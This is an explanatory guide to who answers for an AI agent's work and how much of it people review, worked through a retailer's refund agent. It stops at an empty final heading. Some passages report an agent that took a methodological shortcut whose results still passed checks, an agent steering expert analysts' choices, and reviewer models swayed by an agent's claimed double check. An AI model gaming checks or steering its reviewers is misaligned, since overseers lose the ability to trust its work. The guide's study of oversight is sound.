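# Who answers for an AI agent's work, and how much of it people should review

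## What it means to review an agent's work

An AI agent is an AI system that carries out a task over several steps, with some freedom in how it does so. It uses tools, which are other pieces of software such as a customer database, an email account or a payment system. An organisation that uses an agent has to decide who answers for the agent's work, who checks it, and how much the checking can be reduced once the agent has done well for a while. Managers make similar decisions about new employees. The main difference is volume, since an agent can finish more work in a day than its manager could read in a week.

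Experts have not agreed on one definition of an agent, according to Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA). Its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) says most definitions include some independent planning, deciding and acting, over multiple steps, towards a goal that a user has set. *Trustworthy agents in practice*, by the AI company Anthropic, describes this process as a loop in which the agent plans, acts, observes the result, adjusts, and repeats until it has finished or needs a person's input.

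Older automation has no such loop. In an example from OpenAI's *A business leader’s guide to working with agents*, an automated expense-approval system might freeze because a new vendor field is blank, whereas an agent could work out what the blank means and carry on. A simple chatbot differs from an agent in that it can look up and quote the company's travel policy but cannot organise the trip.

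Suppose a retailer's agent answers 1,000 customer refund requests a week. This is a typical job for an agent. OpenAI's *A practical guide to building agents* gives refund approval as an example of work that suits agents, because it depends on exceptions and context. One customer writes that a $40 lamp arrived cracked. The agent looks up the order, finds the delivery date, compares the case with the returns policy, instructs the payment system to return $40, and sends a reply.

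In this example, an output is the complete answer to one customer, made up of the decision, the payment and the message. It is right if the decision follows the retailer's policy, the amount is correct and the message is true. The steps the agent takes to produce an output are actions. At five actions per request, the week contains 1,000 outputs and 5,000 actions, so a retailer that says it "checks everything" could mean every output or every action.

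### Four things that "human in the loop" can mean

"Human in the loop" is the usual phrase for keeping a person involved in what an AI system does. Industry analyst Fern Halper, quoted by TechTarget, thinks many organisations use it for reassurance without defining what the human does. The phrase can refer to at least four arrangements.

One kind of review is approval of single actions, where the software asks a person for permission before the agent acts. At the retailer, an employee would click "yes" before each payment leaves, seeing the amount and the account but perhaps not the customer's complaint. This works for a handful of actions. When a task needs dozens, people start to stop paying attention to the prompts, as Anthropic acknowledges of its own products. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of its coding agent approve 97% of such prompts,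 though they reject 39% of the plans the agent presents before starting work.

A person can also approve the finished output. The agent does everything except send it, and an employee reads the complaint, the order record, the draft reply and the proposed amount before sending, editing or rejecting the output. IMDA describes how PwC Singapore uses this arrangement for a system that drafts sections of internal reports. Subject specialists check and refine each draft before anyone relies on it.

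Retrospective review happens after the output has taken effect. When an employee reads some of the week's answers on Friday, the customers already have their replies and their money. The employee can still write to a customer whom the agent wrongly refused, but recovering an overpayment is harder. Much of the value of retrospective review is in what the retailer learns about the agent.

People can also stop the agent by switching it off or cutting its access to the payment system. This doesn't require anyone to read any particular output, but somebody has to notice that something is wrong. In practice, people who approve less don't necessarily stop the agent less. Digital Watch reports in *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* that experienced users of Anthropic's coding agent approve fewer individual steps but interrupt it more often.

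Some failures call for little more than switching the agents off. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written with cyber security agencies from four other countries, includes a hypothetical case similar to the retailer's. An attacker takes over a scheduling component that a customer-support agent relies on, and from there reaches the agents that handle billing and refunds. Switching the agents off would stop this attack faster than reading their replies one at a time.

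Either kind of approval can stop a mistake before it reaches the customer. The four arrangements also differ in what the retailer learns from them. If people judge finished outputs, before or after they take effect, the retailer can count how many were wrong. It can't get that count from the off switch or from approving single actions, because every action can be permissible and the result still wrong. The $40 payment, for example, was within the rules and went to the right account, but the customer had asked for a new lamp.

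The organisation decides how much review to require. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, distinguish five roles for the user (operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer) and argue that an agent's autonomy is a design decision, separate from its capability. Even a very capable agent can be required to ask before every step. IMDA, which cites their work, sets out a similar four-level scale, ranging from agents that need a person's approval for every action to agents that work without approval and whose actions people may audit afterwards. If the retailer gets a better model, someone there still has to decide whether to give the agent more autonomy.

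### Error rate, review rate, catch rate and track record

Four terms describe how well review is working. The figures below are for an imagined week in which the refund agent gives 1,000 answers, 40 of them wrong, and an employee reviews 250 of the 1,000, chosen at random.

| Term | Meaning | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Error rate | Share of all outputs that are wrong, whether or not anyone noticed | 40 of 1,000, or 4% |
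| Review rate | Share of outputs that a person reviews | 250 of 1,000, or 25% |
| Catch rate | Share of wrong outputs that a reviewer recognises as wrong when shown them | 8 of 10, or 80% |
| Track record | The reviewed outputs of one agent, in one setup, on one kind of task, with the errors found | 250 reviewed, 8 errors found |

The retailer knows its review rate and the agent's track record, but not the agent's true error rate or the share of errors its reviewer catches. The employee reviews a random quarter of the 1,000 answers, which will contain about 10 of the 40 wrong ones on average. Because the employee recognises 8 of these and passes 2, the retailer records 8 errors in 250 answers, or 3.2%, when the true error rate is 4%.

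The same figures give the number of mistakes that survive. If *N* is the number of outputs, *e* the error rate, *r* the review rate and *c* the catch rate, and if someone corrects every error that a reviewer catches, then

wrong outputs left uncorrected = *N* × *e* × (1 − *r* × *c*)

The example week has 1,000 × 0.04 × (1 − 0.25 × 0.8) = 32 surviving errors. The employee read two of them and let them through, and nobody opened the other 30. Reviewing all 1,000 answers at the same catch rate would reduce the total to 8. Getting below 8 would take better reviewers or a better agent.

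A track record applies only to the setup and kind of task it came from. If the retailer changes the underlying model, rewrites the returns policy or assigns the agent to warranty claims, the record from the 250 reviewed refunds no longer applies.

### The usual practice, and why review shrinks

Much of the published advice suggests the same arrangement. Each agent has a named owner, a person who answers for what it does. People review most or all of a new agent's work, then a sample once the agent has proved reliable.

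Ferrazzi and Smith (2026), in *Your AI agent can be a teammate*, compare the early stage of working with an agent to managing an intern. The manager inspects the work closely, corrects mistakes and gradually widens the intern's responsibilities. They also warn against micromanaging work that the agent can already do reliably. OpenAI says that human intervention is especially important early in deployment, and that risky actions, such as "authorizing large refunds", need human oversight until confidence in the agent's reliability grows. IMDA recommends a gradual rollout, starting for instance with experienced users or lower-risk internal systems.

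All of this is sensible but rather vague. The retailer cannot tell from "until confidence grows" whether 100 clean refunds are enough or 1,000 are needed. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partner agencies are stricter about where to begin, and advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. Small refunds on ordinary orders might qualify, but work that gives an agent unrestricted access to the finance system would not.

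Full review rarely lasts, and the most obvious reason is the time it takes. If a proper check takes three minutes, checking 1,000 answers takes 50 hours, which is more than one person's working week. Checking 10,000 takes 500 hours, or a week of full-time work for about a dozen people. If checking an answer takes as long as writing one, the agent has saved the retailer no time. IMDA accepts that continuous human oversight of every agent workflow "becomes impractical at scale". A reviewer who has just read several hundred correct answers may also read the next one less carefully.

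Reviewing no answers saves the cost of review, but the retailer then can't tell whether the agent got 4 answers wrong that week or 400. Complaints are a poor substitute, because a customer whom the agent wrongly refused will probably write back, while a customer who received $400 for a $40 lamp has less reason to. A retailer that relies on complaints therefore hears mostly about wrongful refusals and misses the overpayments that cost it money. Sampling is a compromise. The retailer pays for a few hours of reading and gets an estimate of the error rate, but the answers outside the sample remain unread, and how to treat them is a separate problem.

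### The objection that a checker is not yet oversight

The arrangement assumes that a person assigned to check an agent's work is able to do so. Passi and Singh dispute this in *The Oversight Fallacy*, a July 2026 report for the research institute Data & Society. They argue that putting a person into a workflow only gives that person a place in it, and that a loop "can exist formally while failing substantively".

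Passi and Singh argue that a person overseeing an agent must know what it can and cannot do, be able to observe what it did, control what it may do, and be able to intervene in time. Intervention depends on the other three, because a pause button is no use to someone who cannot tell what the agent has done or when to press it. Yet they find that the makers of the agents they studied put most effort into intervention and some into control, partly because a confirmation prompt is easier to build than a readable account of the agent's work.

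Their best evidence comes from fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory. Researchers there asked an agent to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a light on and with it off. The accepted method is to average each fly's speed and then average across the flies. The agent instead used one fly to represent the whole group. That fly happened to move at close to the group's mean speed, so the final numbers fell within tolerance and passed. The team found the fault only when it reviewed how the agent had produced the numbers.

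Reading an agent's steps can take a long time. Passi and Singh cite a study in which five cooperating agents answered a trivia question about the birthplaces of American presidents. The agents exchanged 90 messages, and the log a person would have to read to audit the answer was 7,230 words long. That is too much for a reviewer who has three minutes per item.

When an organisation names someone to check an agent's work but doesn't give them the time, information or authority to do so, that person is likely to take the blame for failures they had little power to prevent. Passi and Singh call such a person a "moral crumple zone", a term they borrow from the researcher Madeleine Clare Elish.

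The method matters for refunds too, though less than in science, where a right number from a wrong method is not a result. A customer who gets the correct $40 for a bad reason has no complaint, but the retailer also uses that answer as evidence about the agent. Suppose the policy allows 30 days for a change of mind and 90 days for damage, and the cracked lamp arrived 33 days ago. An agent that misreads the date as 23 days ago and applies the change-of-mind rule will still pay the right refund. A reviewer who checks only the amount will record a success and miss an error that could lead to a wrong decision for the next customer.

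The report offers cases and argument but does not measure how often human checking fails. Passi and Singh do not want less checking. They call auditing after the fact necessary, and they grant that agents lose much of their practical value if people must review every action. They object to treating the appointment of a reviewer as sufficient, and the formula above supports their objection. If the retailer's reviewers read all 1,000 answers but recognised only one error in ten, 36 of the 40 wrong answers would go uncorrected, while the retailer would report a review rate of 100%.

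Passi and Singh recommend that organisations deploying agents dedicate time, training and staff to oversight, and state clearly who may halt the agent, revoke its access, inspect its records, demand a rerun or contest an output. At the retailer, this means the reviewer can see the complaint, the order and the policy beside the agent's answer, has enough time to read them, and can reverse a refund decision without asking permission.

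## Naming a business owner for each agent

A reviewer with enough time and authority can correct a bad refund, but someone else has to decide how many bad refunds the retailer will tolerate, how many hours of review it will pay for, and whether the agent should handle refunds at all. Those decisions belong to the agent's owner, the named person on the business side who answers for the agent's purpose, its output and whether it keeps running. At the retailer, the obvious candidate is the returns manager, who already answers for the refunds employees issue.

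The owner needs to know more about the work than about the software. A returns manager, for example, should know the returns policy, which systems the agent can reach and how many errors reviewers have found so far, but not necessarily how the underlying model works. The manager should also be able to state the agent's purpose narrowly enough to make clear what it may not do. "Improve customer service" is too broad, but if the purpose is "answer refund requests on orders of up to $200", the technical administrator knows to block a $900 payment.

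Accepting an error rate and setting a review rate are closely linked decisions. With the example week's 40 wrong answers and 80% catch rate, leaving no more than 20 errors uncorrected means reviewing 62.5% of the answers, since 40 × (1 − 0.625 × 0.8) = 20. At three minutes each, that takes about 31 hours a week. Leaving no more than 10 means reviewing about 94%, which takes 47 hours. Catching those extra ten errors takes about 16 more hours, or roughly an hour and a half each. Whether avoiding a wrong answer about a $40 lamp is worth that time is a business question that a technical administrator has no basis for answering.

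The owner also has to be able to suspend the agent without asking permission. This takes some planning, because at 1,000 requests a week, about 200 customers will write in each working day the agent is off.

### Sponsors, owners and managers in Microsoft Entra

Organisations use Microsoft Entra to control who can sign in to their software and what each account can reach. One of its products, Entra Agent ID, gives AI agents their own accounts, called agent identities. Microsoft divides responsibility for each identity among a sponsor, an owner and a manager. These terms are confusing because the business owner is the one Microsoft calls the sponsor, while Microsoft's "owner" is a technical administrator.

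| | Sponsor (business owner) | Owner (technical administrator) | Manager |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mandatory? | Yes, from creation | No | No |
| Who can hold the role | People and some kinds of group | People and software accounts, but not groups | People |
| Change settings and credentials | No | Yes | No |
| Request access for the agent | Yes | Yes | Yes, for the agent's user account |
| Disable the agent | Yes | Yes | No |
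| Re-enable the agent | No | Yes | No |
| Delete the agent | Only in a way that others can undo | Yes, permanently if need be | No |
| Change who holds the roles | Sponsors only | Owners and sponsors | No |

Managers have the least power of the three. They can see the agents that report to them in the organisation's hierarchy, much as they see employees, but must ask someone else to change or delete one.

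Microsoft's documentation used to say that sponsors could enable agents. *Agent Owners Sponsors Managers* (2026), a page on Entra Diff that tracks changes to the documentation, shows that Microsoft corrected this in September 2026. Under the corrected version, a sponsor who disables an agent by mistake has to ask a technical owner or an administrator to re-enable it. However, a governance overview on Microsoft's main documentation site says sponsors can both enable and disable agents. Before relying on either description, an organisation would do well to have a sponsor try disabling and re-enabling an unimportant agent.

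It makes sense to make an agent easier to stop than to restart, because a second person then has to agree that the problem is over. But a returns manager who sees odd payments on a Saturday, and can stop the agent at once, may hesitate because it might have to stay off until Monday, when someone in IT can restart it.

Microsoft expects sponsors to help during security incidents by judging whether an agent's behaviour is normal, which technical staff often can't tell. For example, technical staff may not know whether three hundred refunds in an hour are due to an attack or to a product recall the day before.

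When a sponsor disables an agent, other agents may stop too, depending on how the organisation set up its accounts. According to Microsoft, an organisation can disable one agent, every agent built from the same template (a "blueprint"), or all of its agents. Microsoft recommends giving each agent a separate identity so that people can switch one off without affecting the others. But in Microsoft Foundry, a tool for building agents, unpublished agents in the same project share one identity, so disabling that identity to stop one agent would cut off the rest too.

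If someone creates an agent in Entra without naming a sponsor, Entra makes that person the sponsor, unless they hold one of its agent-administrator roles. Microsoft exempts these administrators to avoid overburdening them with responsibility for individual agents. A program that creates an agent without acting for a user has to supply a sponsor. The sponsor field is therefore filled from the start, but it may name a developer who doesn't know the business rules the agent should follow, such as the returns policy.

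Entra manages identity and access, so a retailer using it would need to record the accepted error rate and the review rate somewhere else.

### Four roles at PwC Singapore

PwC Singapore's report-drafting system, which IMDA describes as a case study, has a broader division of responsibility. The system consists of three agents that work mostly in sequence, and PwC splits accountability for them four ways:

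- The use case owner confirms that the system serves a legitimate business need, and remains accountable for responsible use and for making sure that suitable human oversight is in place.
- The technology risk management team helps to assess risks and advises on controls, such as who may use the system and which data sources it may reach.
- The AI Factory, PwC's development team, designs, builds and monitors the system. It also watches for changes to the underlying models and manages updates, so that users don't have to.
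- End users and subject specialists check the drafts for accuracy, completeness and method.

PwC's use case owner does roughly the same job as an Entra sponsor, and its AI Factory does roughly the same job as an Entra technical owner. Entra has no equivalent of the risk team or the specialists because it does not deal with the quality of the work. In PwC's arrangement, one person is responsible for making sure the work is checked, and other people check it. The retailer's returns manager therefore doesn't have to check refunds all day, but can't blame the reviewers if there were too few.

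When an organisation buys an agent from an outside supplier, the agent's owner still has to be someone inside the organisation. IMDA advises the organisation to use the contract to settle obligations such as security and performance guarantees, and to reconsider the deployment if gaps remain.

### How ownership fails

The simplest failure is that the owner leaves. Microsoft's governance overview says that Entra automatically transfers a departing sponsor's agents to that person's manager. Microsoft also lists the transfer as a task that administrators can add to an automated workflow for leavers. Microsoft's *Configure Lifecycle Workflows for Sponsor Mover/Leaver Scenarios* warns that without such workflows the transfer happens silently. Someone could become responsible for a refund agent without being told. A change of owner is a reason to review more of the agent's work for a while.

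Entra has a partial safeguard for neglected agents. An organisation can limit how long an agent has access to a system, and Entra notifies the sponsor as the end date approaches. If the sponsor ignores the notice, the access expires. A forgotten refund agent would lose its access to the payment system, and the resulting complaints would at least prompt someone to investigate. Microsoft also recommends that sponsors confirm every 6 to 12 months that each agent is still needed and properly configured, and that organisations search every quarter for agents with no sponsor or no recent activity.

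If the organisation names a group, there may also be times when nobody in it acts. Entra allows up to 100 sponsors for an agent, including up to five groups, and every member of a sponsoring group has the sponsor's rights. This is useful when someone is on holiday, but each member can assume that another is paying attention. Microsoft's *Add and manage owners and sponsors for agent identities and blueprints* also warns that changes to a group with automatic membership rules can take up to 24 hours to take effect, so a new team leader might be unable to stop the agent on their first day.

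The worry about groups has some experimental support. *Automation*, the psychologist Linda Skitka's final report to NASA, describes an experiment in which 144 students flew simulated flights, either alone or in pairs. An automated aid told them when to respond to events, but it failed to announce six events and gave six wrong instructions. Participants knew that the aid was fallible and that their gauges and map were always right. On average they missed 1.85 of the six unannounced events and followed 3.25 of the six wrong instructions, and a second crew member made no significant difference to either figure. The second person also had arithmetic problems to work through, so the comparison with busy colleagues is fairly apt. However, the students were watching gauges, and the experiment didn't test whether two people would neglect an agent for months.

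An agent's builder can end up as its owner even when another department uses the results. Microsoft says creators often sponsor unpublished agents, while sponsors of published ones typically come from the teams using them. Someone has to replace the developer with the returns manager, and a good time to do it is before the agent goes into production, when Microsoft recommends that an identity administrator check the sponsor.

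One person can end up owning too many agents. If an owner needs half an hour a week to read the findings on each agent, 20 agents take 10 hours a week. This is more likely when managers inherit agents from employees who leave. A manager who loses four employees with five agents each takes on 20 without choosing any of them. The organisation can list agents by owner and reassign some when an owner no longer has time to read all the findings.

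### An ownership record for the refund agent

The retailer could prevent most of these failures with a short record that the owner signs before the agent starts. The names and figures below are invented.

| Entry | Refund agent |
|---|---|
| Purpose | Answer refund requests on orders of up to $200 under the returns policy. No exchanges or warranty claims |
| Owner | Helen Barratt, returns manager |
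| Deputy | Imran Qureshi, returns team leader, who can also suspend the agent |
| Technical administrator | Petra Novak, IT, who configures and restarts the agent but may not change its model without Barratt's consent |
| Reviewers | Two returns clerks, 25 hours a week each |
| Accepted errors | About 40 wrong answers per 1,000 before review, and 10 uncorrected after it |
| Review rate | 100%, before the reply and payment go out |
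| Suspend if | Reviewers find more than 50 errors in a week, or a payment goes to the wrong account |
| During a suspension | Returns clerks answer by hand, with help from the telephone team |
| Owner's time | Three hours a week. Barratt owns two other agents |
| Next confirmation | 1 March 2027, or earlier if the owner, the model or the returns policy changes |

The entries have to agree with one another. Full review takes 50 hours a week, which the two clerks have between them. It leaves about 8 errors uncorrected in an average week, within the limit of 10. The clerks would find about 32 errors in an average week, so finding more than 50 would be well outside the usual variation. If the retailer gave the clerks only 20 hours, Barratt would have to accept more uncorrected errors or refuse to sign.

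### Whether accountable people check more carefully

Naming an owner lets people know whom to call, which is useful even if it changes nobody's behaviour. Advocates often also claim that people check automated work more carefully when they have to answer for it. Kathleen Mosier, Skitka and colleagues tested this claim in the 1990s as part of their research on automation bias, the tendency to accept an automated system's output without checking it enough.

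*Decision Making In A High-Tech World* (Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, 1996) reports two experiments, one with students and one with commercial pilots, in which participants performed simulated flight tasks with automated aids. In both, participants who felt accountable for how they used the automation were significantly more likely to verify that it was correct, and made significantly fewer errors. Because this compares people who felt accountable with people who didn't, it can't show whether feeling accountable caused the difference. Conscientious pilots might both feel accountable and check the instruments, in which case telling a careless pilot to feel accountable might do nothing.

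The team's 1998 study of pilots, *Automation Bias*, gives some reason to think so. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues had pilots of aircraft with computerised displays fly simulated flights, and varied how accountable the experiment made them. This had no significant effect on performance. When the researchers went back over the data, they again found that pilots who felt personally accountable double-checked more and made fewer errors. Pilots also tended to "remember" seeing cues that they had expected but that had not appeared. Asking a reviewer afterwards whether they looked at the order record is therefore a weak test of whether they did.

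A later flight simulation by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, published in 2000, had more favourable results for accountability. *Check the box!*, a 2023 paper on AI in recruitment, summarises the finding as showing that making people responsible for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions can reduce automation bias. If this carries over to offices, Barratt should have to answer for how many wrong refunds get through, not just for whether someone clicked "approved" on each refund.

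The recruitment researchers also ran an experiment in which people chose job applicants with the help of an AI system. Participants who had learned about the system's errors verified its work more, but those who had been told about their responsibility did not. Skitka found something similar in the experiment with pairs. Explaining the aid's typical errors to students reduced the number of wrong instructions they followed from 3.84 out of six with ordinary training to 2.59, although it did not help them notice events that the aid had missed. Telling students that they must verify the aid's instructions didn't reduce the number they wrongly followed, and neither did displaying "Verify" beside each instruction. The retailer would probably get more from showing reviewers last month's wrong refunds than from reminding them of their duties.

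The evidence on accountability is thin, given how much people rely on it. Wilkins (2019), in *Can Accountability be Instilled, in the Absence of an Authority Figure*, found only two published studies of accountability in people's work with automation. Wilkins points out that earlier experiments had a researcher in the room acting as an authority figure, and that nobody knows how long the effect lasts. Both limits matter here because an agent's owner has to stay attentive for months, mostly with nobody watching. Wilkins ran a computer simulation with 40 participants and no authority figure, and told half of them to expect an interview afterwards. The groups differed significantly on 3 of 11 measures, which Wilkins calls suggestive but not conclusive.

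### Blame without control

A more serious worry is that naming an owner could do harm. Madeleine Clare Elish argues that the nearest person in an automated system can become a "moral crumple zone". Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, that person can absorb the blame and so protect the technology and the organisation behind it. One of Elish's cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, where much of the blame fell on operators whose control room had given them misleading information.

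Suppose the retailer's IT department moves the refund agent to a new model on a Thursday night without telling Barratt, and by Saturday the agent has overpaid customers by $9,000. Barratt is the owner on record but did not know about the change and could not have prevented it. Similarly, an Entra sponsor can stop the agent after noticing a problem but cannot change the settings that caused it. Without a named owner, the retailer might at least have to ask how IT makes such changes.

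The usual reply is that ownership must come with authority and time, which Passi and Singh also ask for on behalf of reviewers. Under the retailer's record, Novak can't change the model without Barratt's consent, and if IT changes it anyway, IT answers for the result. The record also gives Barratt three hours a week for the agent. Tech Policy Press' *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* argues that scarce time and productivity targets push people from scrutiny towards routine acceptance. An owner whose bonus depends on fast refunds is under that pressure as much as any reviewer.

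This reply is correct but incomplete, because a retailer can write that Barratt may suspend the agent and still punish Barratt for doing so on the busiest Saturday of the year. The reply would be more convincing if an owner had already suspended an agent over what turned out to be a false alarm without being punished.

### Checking that the owner understands the agent

An owner with plenty of authority and time may still have lost track of what the agent does. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026) propose a way to check for this in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*. They focus on the companies that build the most advanced AI, where AI now writes most of the code. They quote the OpenAI researcher Daniel Selsam, who says human researchers are "losing the ability and the will to take true ownership" of such work.

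A comprehension audit resembles an oral examination. Independent auditors choose a piece of work, such as an experiment or a change to a training method, and study it before telling the people responsible. They then call those people to a meeting of perhaps 90 minutes, soon enough that nobody has time to cram. The team must explain what the work does, why they designed it that way and how it fails. They may use AI to find and display documents but not to produce answers. The auditors are checking whether the team understood the work when they approved it. At least one person must be able to answer adequately about each important aspect, but nobody has to explain a model's inner workings beyond what the industry understands.

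The auditors grade the work as a pass, a conditional pass or a failure. After a failure, the company must pause any release that depends on the work until the team fixes the gap, and a unit that fails repeatedly can lose its permission to release anything. The team can appeal. Bodkin and colleagues insist that failing should not lead to discipline or a worse performance review, which partly addresses Elish's concern. They also suggest that when someone who understood an important system leaves, those who continue the work should get about two months to show that they understand it.

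The number of audits needed to find poor understanding depends on how common it is. If a share *f* of the work would fail an audit and auditors choose *n* pieces at random, the chance of finding at least one failure is 1 − (1 − *f*)^*n*, assuming failures are independent. A 99% chance takes 17 audits if the failure rate is 25% and 90 if it is 5%. Bodkin and colleagues therefore want auditors to choose some work at random and some because of warning signs.

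A retailer could borrow the idea on a much smaller scale. Once a quarter, someone from another department could pick two of the agent's recent answers and ask Barratt why the agent decided as it did. Barratt should know, for instance, that the policy's time limit for damage applied to the cracked lamp, not the one for a change of mind. The questioner could also ask how many errors reviewers found last month and who restarts the agent after a suspension. Half an hour would probably be enough.

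So far, comprehension audits are only a proposal. Bodkin and colleagues offer evidence that human review comments per line of code have declined in leading open-source AI projects. This supports their account of the problem, but they offer no evidence that audits improve understanding. They expect audits to make people more careful, citing the 1996 experiments, but those compared people by how accountable they felt. When researchers imposed accountability in the 1998 study, they found no significant effect. The case for using audits to detect what people don't understand is therefore stronger than the case for using them to motivate people.

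Bodkin and colleagues take part of their approach from banking, where supervisors expect banks to document their models, log problems and fix them. US regulators revised their guidance on such models in 2026 but excluded generative and agentic AI as "novel and rapidly evolving". A US bank with a refund agent can use the guidance's documentation practices, but it has to work out its own rules for who owns the agent.

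## Deciding who reviews and what always needs approval

The ownership record for the refund agent names two returns clerks as its reviewers. The retailer could instead have chosen Barratt, the people who use the agent's output, a separate quality team, or a second AI model that reads everything first. These reviewers would notice different mistakes and cost different amounts, and some would benefit if the agent looked good.

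### People who could review the refund agent

An owner is well placed to notice when an answer follows a returns policy that no longer makes business sense. But Barratt has only three hours a week for the agent, and reading 60 answers at three minutes each would take all of that time. Barratt also signed off on the agent, so a poor record reflects badly on that decision.

People who use the output can check it with little extra effort because they have to read it anyway. They want it to be right, but they also want it quickly, and they notice only what affects their own work. The retailer's accounts clerk, who matches refunds to orders every month, would spot a payment with no matching order but would miss a wrongly refused refund, because a refusal leaves no payment to match.

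Subject specialists can judge whether the agent used the right method as well as whether the result looks plausible. The returns clerks are specialists and fairly cheap, but a doctor or lawyer who reviews an agent's work may cost more than the agent saves. Specialists also need to know how the agent tends to fail. For example, X0PA, a recruitment software company in IMDA's case studies, trains recruiters to watch for candidates with non-standard career paths, whom its agents may misjudge. The clerks may also have a conflict of interest, because they may lose hours if the agent needs less checking.

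Expertise doesn't stop an agent from influencing a reviewer. Anthropic had 50 professional analysts carry out a statistical analysis with its coding agent. Each key decision had two defensible options, and the researchers randomly chose which one the agent would favour. The analysts mostly went along with the agent, and few later cited it as a reason for their choices. This suggests that on borderline refunds, a clerk should read the complaint and decide before seeing the agent's decision. The test doesn't show that experts miss outright errors, since both options were defensible.

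A separate quality team, reporting to someone other than Barratt, has the least to gain from a flattering record. It can also apply one standard to several agents and notice when one department grades more leniently than another. But it costs extra, knows less about returns than the clerks do, and may look for trivial faults to show that it is needed. A small retailer could get much of the benefit by borrowing someone from finance for two hours a week.

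### An AI model as first reader

An AI model can read all 1,000 answers and pass the doubtful ones to the clerks. Cyber Sierra, another company in IMDA's case studies, uses a model this way in a system that fills in security questionnaires. The model checks that each answer addresses the question, agrees with the documents the agent retrieved, and contains no unsupported claims. If an answer still fails these checks after three rounds, the system abandons the attempt.

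This kind of check depends on the documents being current, because an answer can agree with an expired policy and still be wrong. Cyber Sierra's developers found that their agent made mistakes when it drew on expired policies. They solved this by recording each document's version and expiry date, so that the agent received only current documents.

*Beyond Accuracy* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) tested how well AI models review compliance-style work. It used 19 tasks built from real restaurant reviews. In one, a user wanted a French restaurant in Nashville with good food, good service and low prices. An assistant recommended either a restaurant that met all three criteria or one that was too expensive, and the evidence always included a review complaining about the price. Five models accepted or rejected each recommendation, producing 4,551 usable judgments.

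The researchers kept the recommendation and the evidence the same, but varied the assistant's account of its own work and whether each review named the restaurant it described. The account was absent, short, detailed, or detailed with an added claim that the assistant had double-checked the criterion the wrong restaurant failed.

The reviewing models rejected wrong recommendations even when a confident account supported them. They rejected 99.3% when there was no account and 100% when there was a detailed one, and 98% of those rejections named the right fault. But the models also raised false alarms by rejecting correct recommendations. When the reviews didn't include restaurant names, the false alarm rate across the five models rose from 39% with no account to 60% with a detailed one.

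| Model | False alarms, no account | False alarms, account claiming a double check | The same account, with restaurant names |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 58% | 96% | 65% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 53% | 75% | 54% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 37% | 58% | 30% |

The two other models, both versions of Anthropic's Claude Opus, started at 22% and 26% and rose only to 30% and 37%. Chen and colleagues conclude that the longer accounts made the susceptible models more willing to reject work but no worse at telling good work from bad. The remedy is therefore to change the evidence labels, shorten the account or adjust the threshold for rejection, and not necessarily to use a more capable model. A stated confidence score would not have helped with the worst case, Qwen, whose average confidence was 94.4 out of 100 when it wrongly rejected a recommendation and 94.9 when it correctly accepted one.

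False alarms matter more at the retailer, where 960 of the agent's 1,000 weekly answers are correct, than in the experiment, where half the recommendations were wrong. A first reader with a 39% false-alarm rate would flag about 374 correct answers along with the 40 wrong ones, and the clerks would need about 21 hours to read all 414. At 60%, it would flag 616 answers, which would take 31 hours to read. Both are less than the 50 hours of full review, but nine in ten flags would be mistaken, and the clerks might stop taking them seriously. At 5%, Gemma's rate with labelled evidence and no account, the clerks would have only 88 answers to read.

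Detection probably won't be near-perfect in other settings, because each task had a single clear fault and the evidence for it was always on screen. A model given only the complaint and the agent's reply cannot detect that the agent misread the delivery date.

A model that reviews the agent's answers can be biased towards them, even though it has no job to protect. Chen and colleagues cite earlier research showing that models tend to rate their own outputs more highly, so the retailer should avoid using the same model to write and review answers. The person at the retailer who sets the threshold for flagging an answer may also want fewer flags. The review rate counts only answers that people read, so an answer read only by a model counts as unreviewed.

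### The work of supervising agents

Supervising agents takes time even when other agents do some of the checking. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026), the company's study of its own staff, calls the work of managing agents "meta-work". The study found that meta-work rose from 10% to 22% of employees' interactive sessions with Claude, Anthropic's AI model (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’*), between autumn 2025 and spring 2026 (Fortin, 2026, *At Anthropic, AI agents wait on people 80% of the time*).

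The 22% covers more than checking. According to *Anthropic 사내 고용 변화* (2026), a Korean summary of the study, an automated classifier identified meta-work from 2,000 one-line descriptions of chats. Meta-work included planning and reviewing for other agents, but also building dashboards, writing reusable instructions and documenting ways of working. The figure is also a share of sessions, not of working hours.

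Wilmers and colleagues also estimated how long employees would need to read everything their agents wrote in a week, at 250 words a minute. Hochstein (2026), in *Anthropic and the changing nature of work*, reports 12 hours in marketing and communications, 26 in legal and policy, 43 in finance and accounting, and 424 in engineering and research, which is more than the 168 hours in a week. These figures cover only reading, and comparing an answer with an order record would take longer. Anthropic is an extreme case, but a retailer that adds a first reader should still budget for someone to update that reader's instructions when the returns policy changes.

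### Who should judge the record

Whoever gains from a lower review rate should not decide alone whether the agent's work justifies it. If the retailer cuts review from 100% to 25%, it saves 37.5 hours a week, or nearly $49,000 a year at $25 an hour. If the clerks' wages come out of Barratt's budget, Barratt gets credit for the saving.

This can distort the record even if nobody lies. Suppose the clerks find 32 errors in 1,000 answers and Barratt decides that 12 of them were judgement calls. Each decision may be defensible, but together they lower the recorded error rate from 3.2% to 2%. A supplier that charges for each request its agent resolves has a similar reason to argue over borderline cases, and so does a developer whose project depends on the agent's success.

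The clerks have the opposite incentive if fewer errors would mean fewer hours for them. The retailer could promise them other work, and that promise is easier to make before the agent starts than after its record turns out to be good.

The clerks could reasonably record errors, someone in finance could settle disputed ones, and Barratt could propose a lower review rate, which finance must agree to. Finance wants savings too, so the person there who agrees should answer for refund losses as well as wages. Barratt can raise the review rate alone, because a mistaken increase only adds some reading time.

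### What needs approval however good the record

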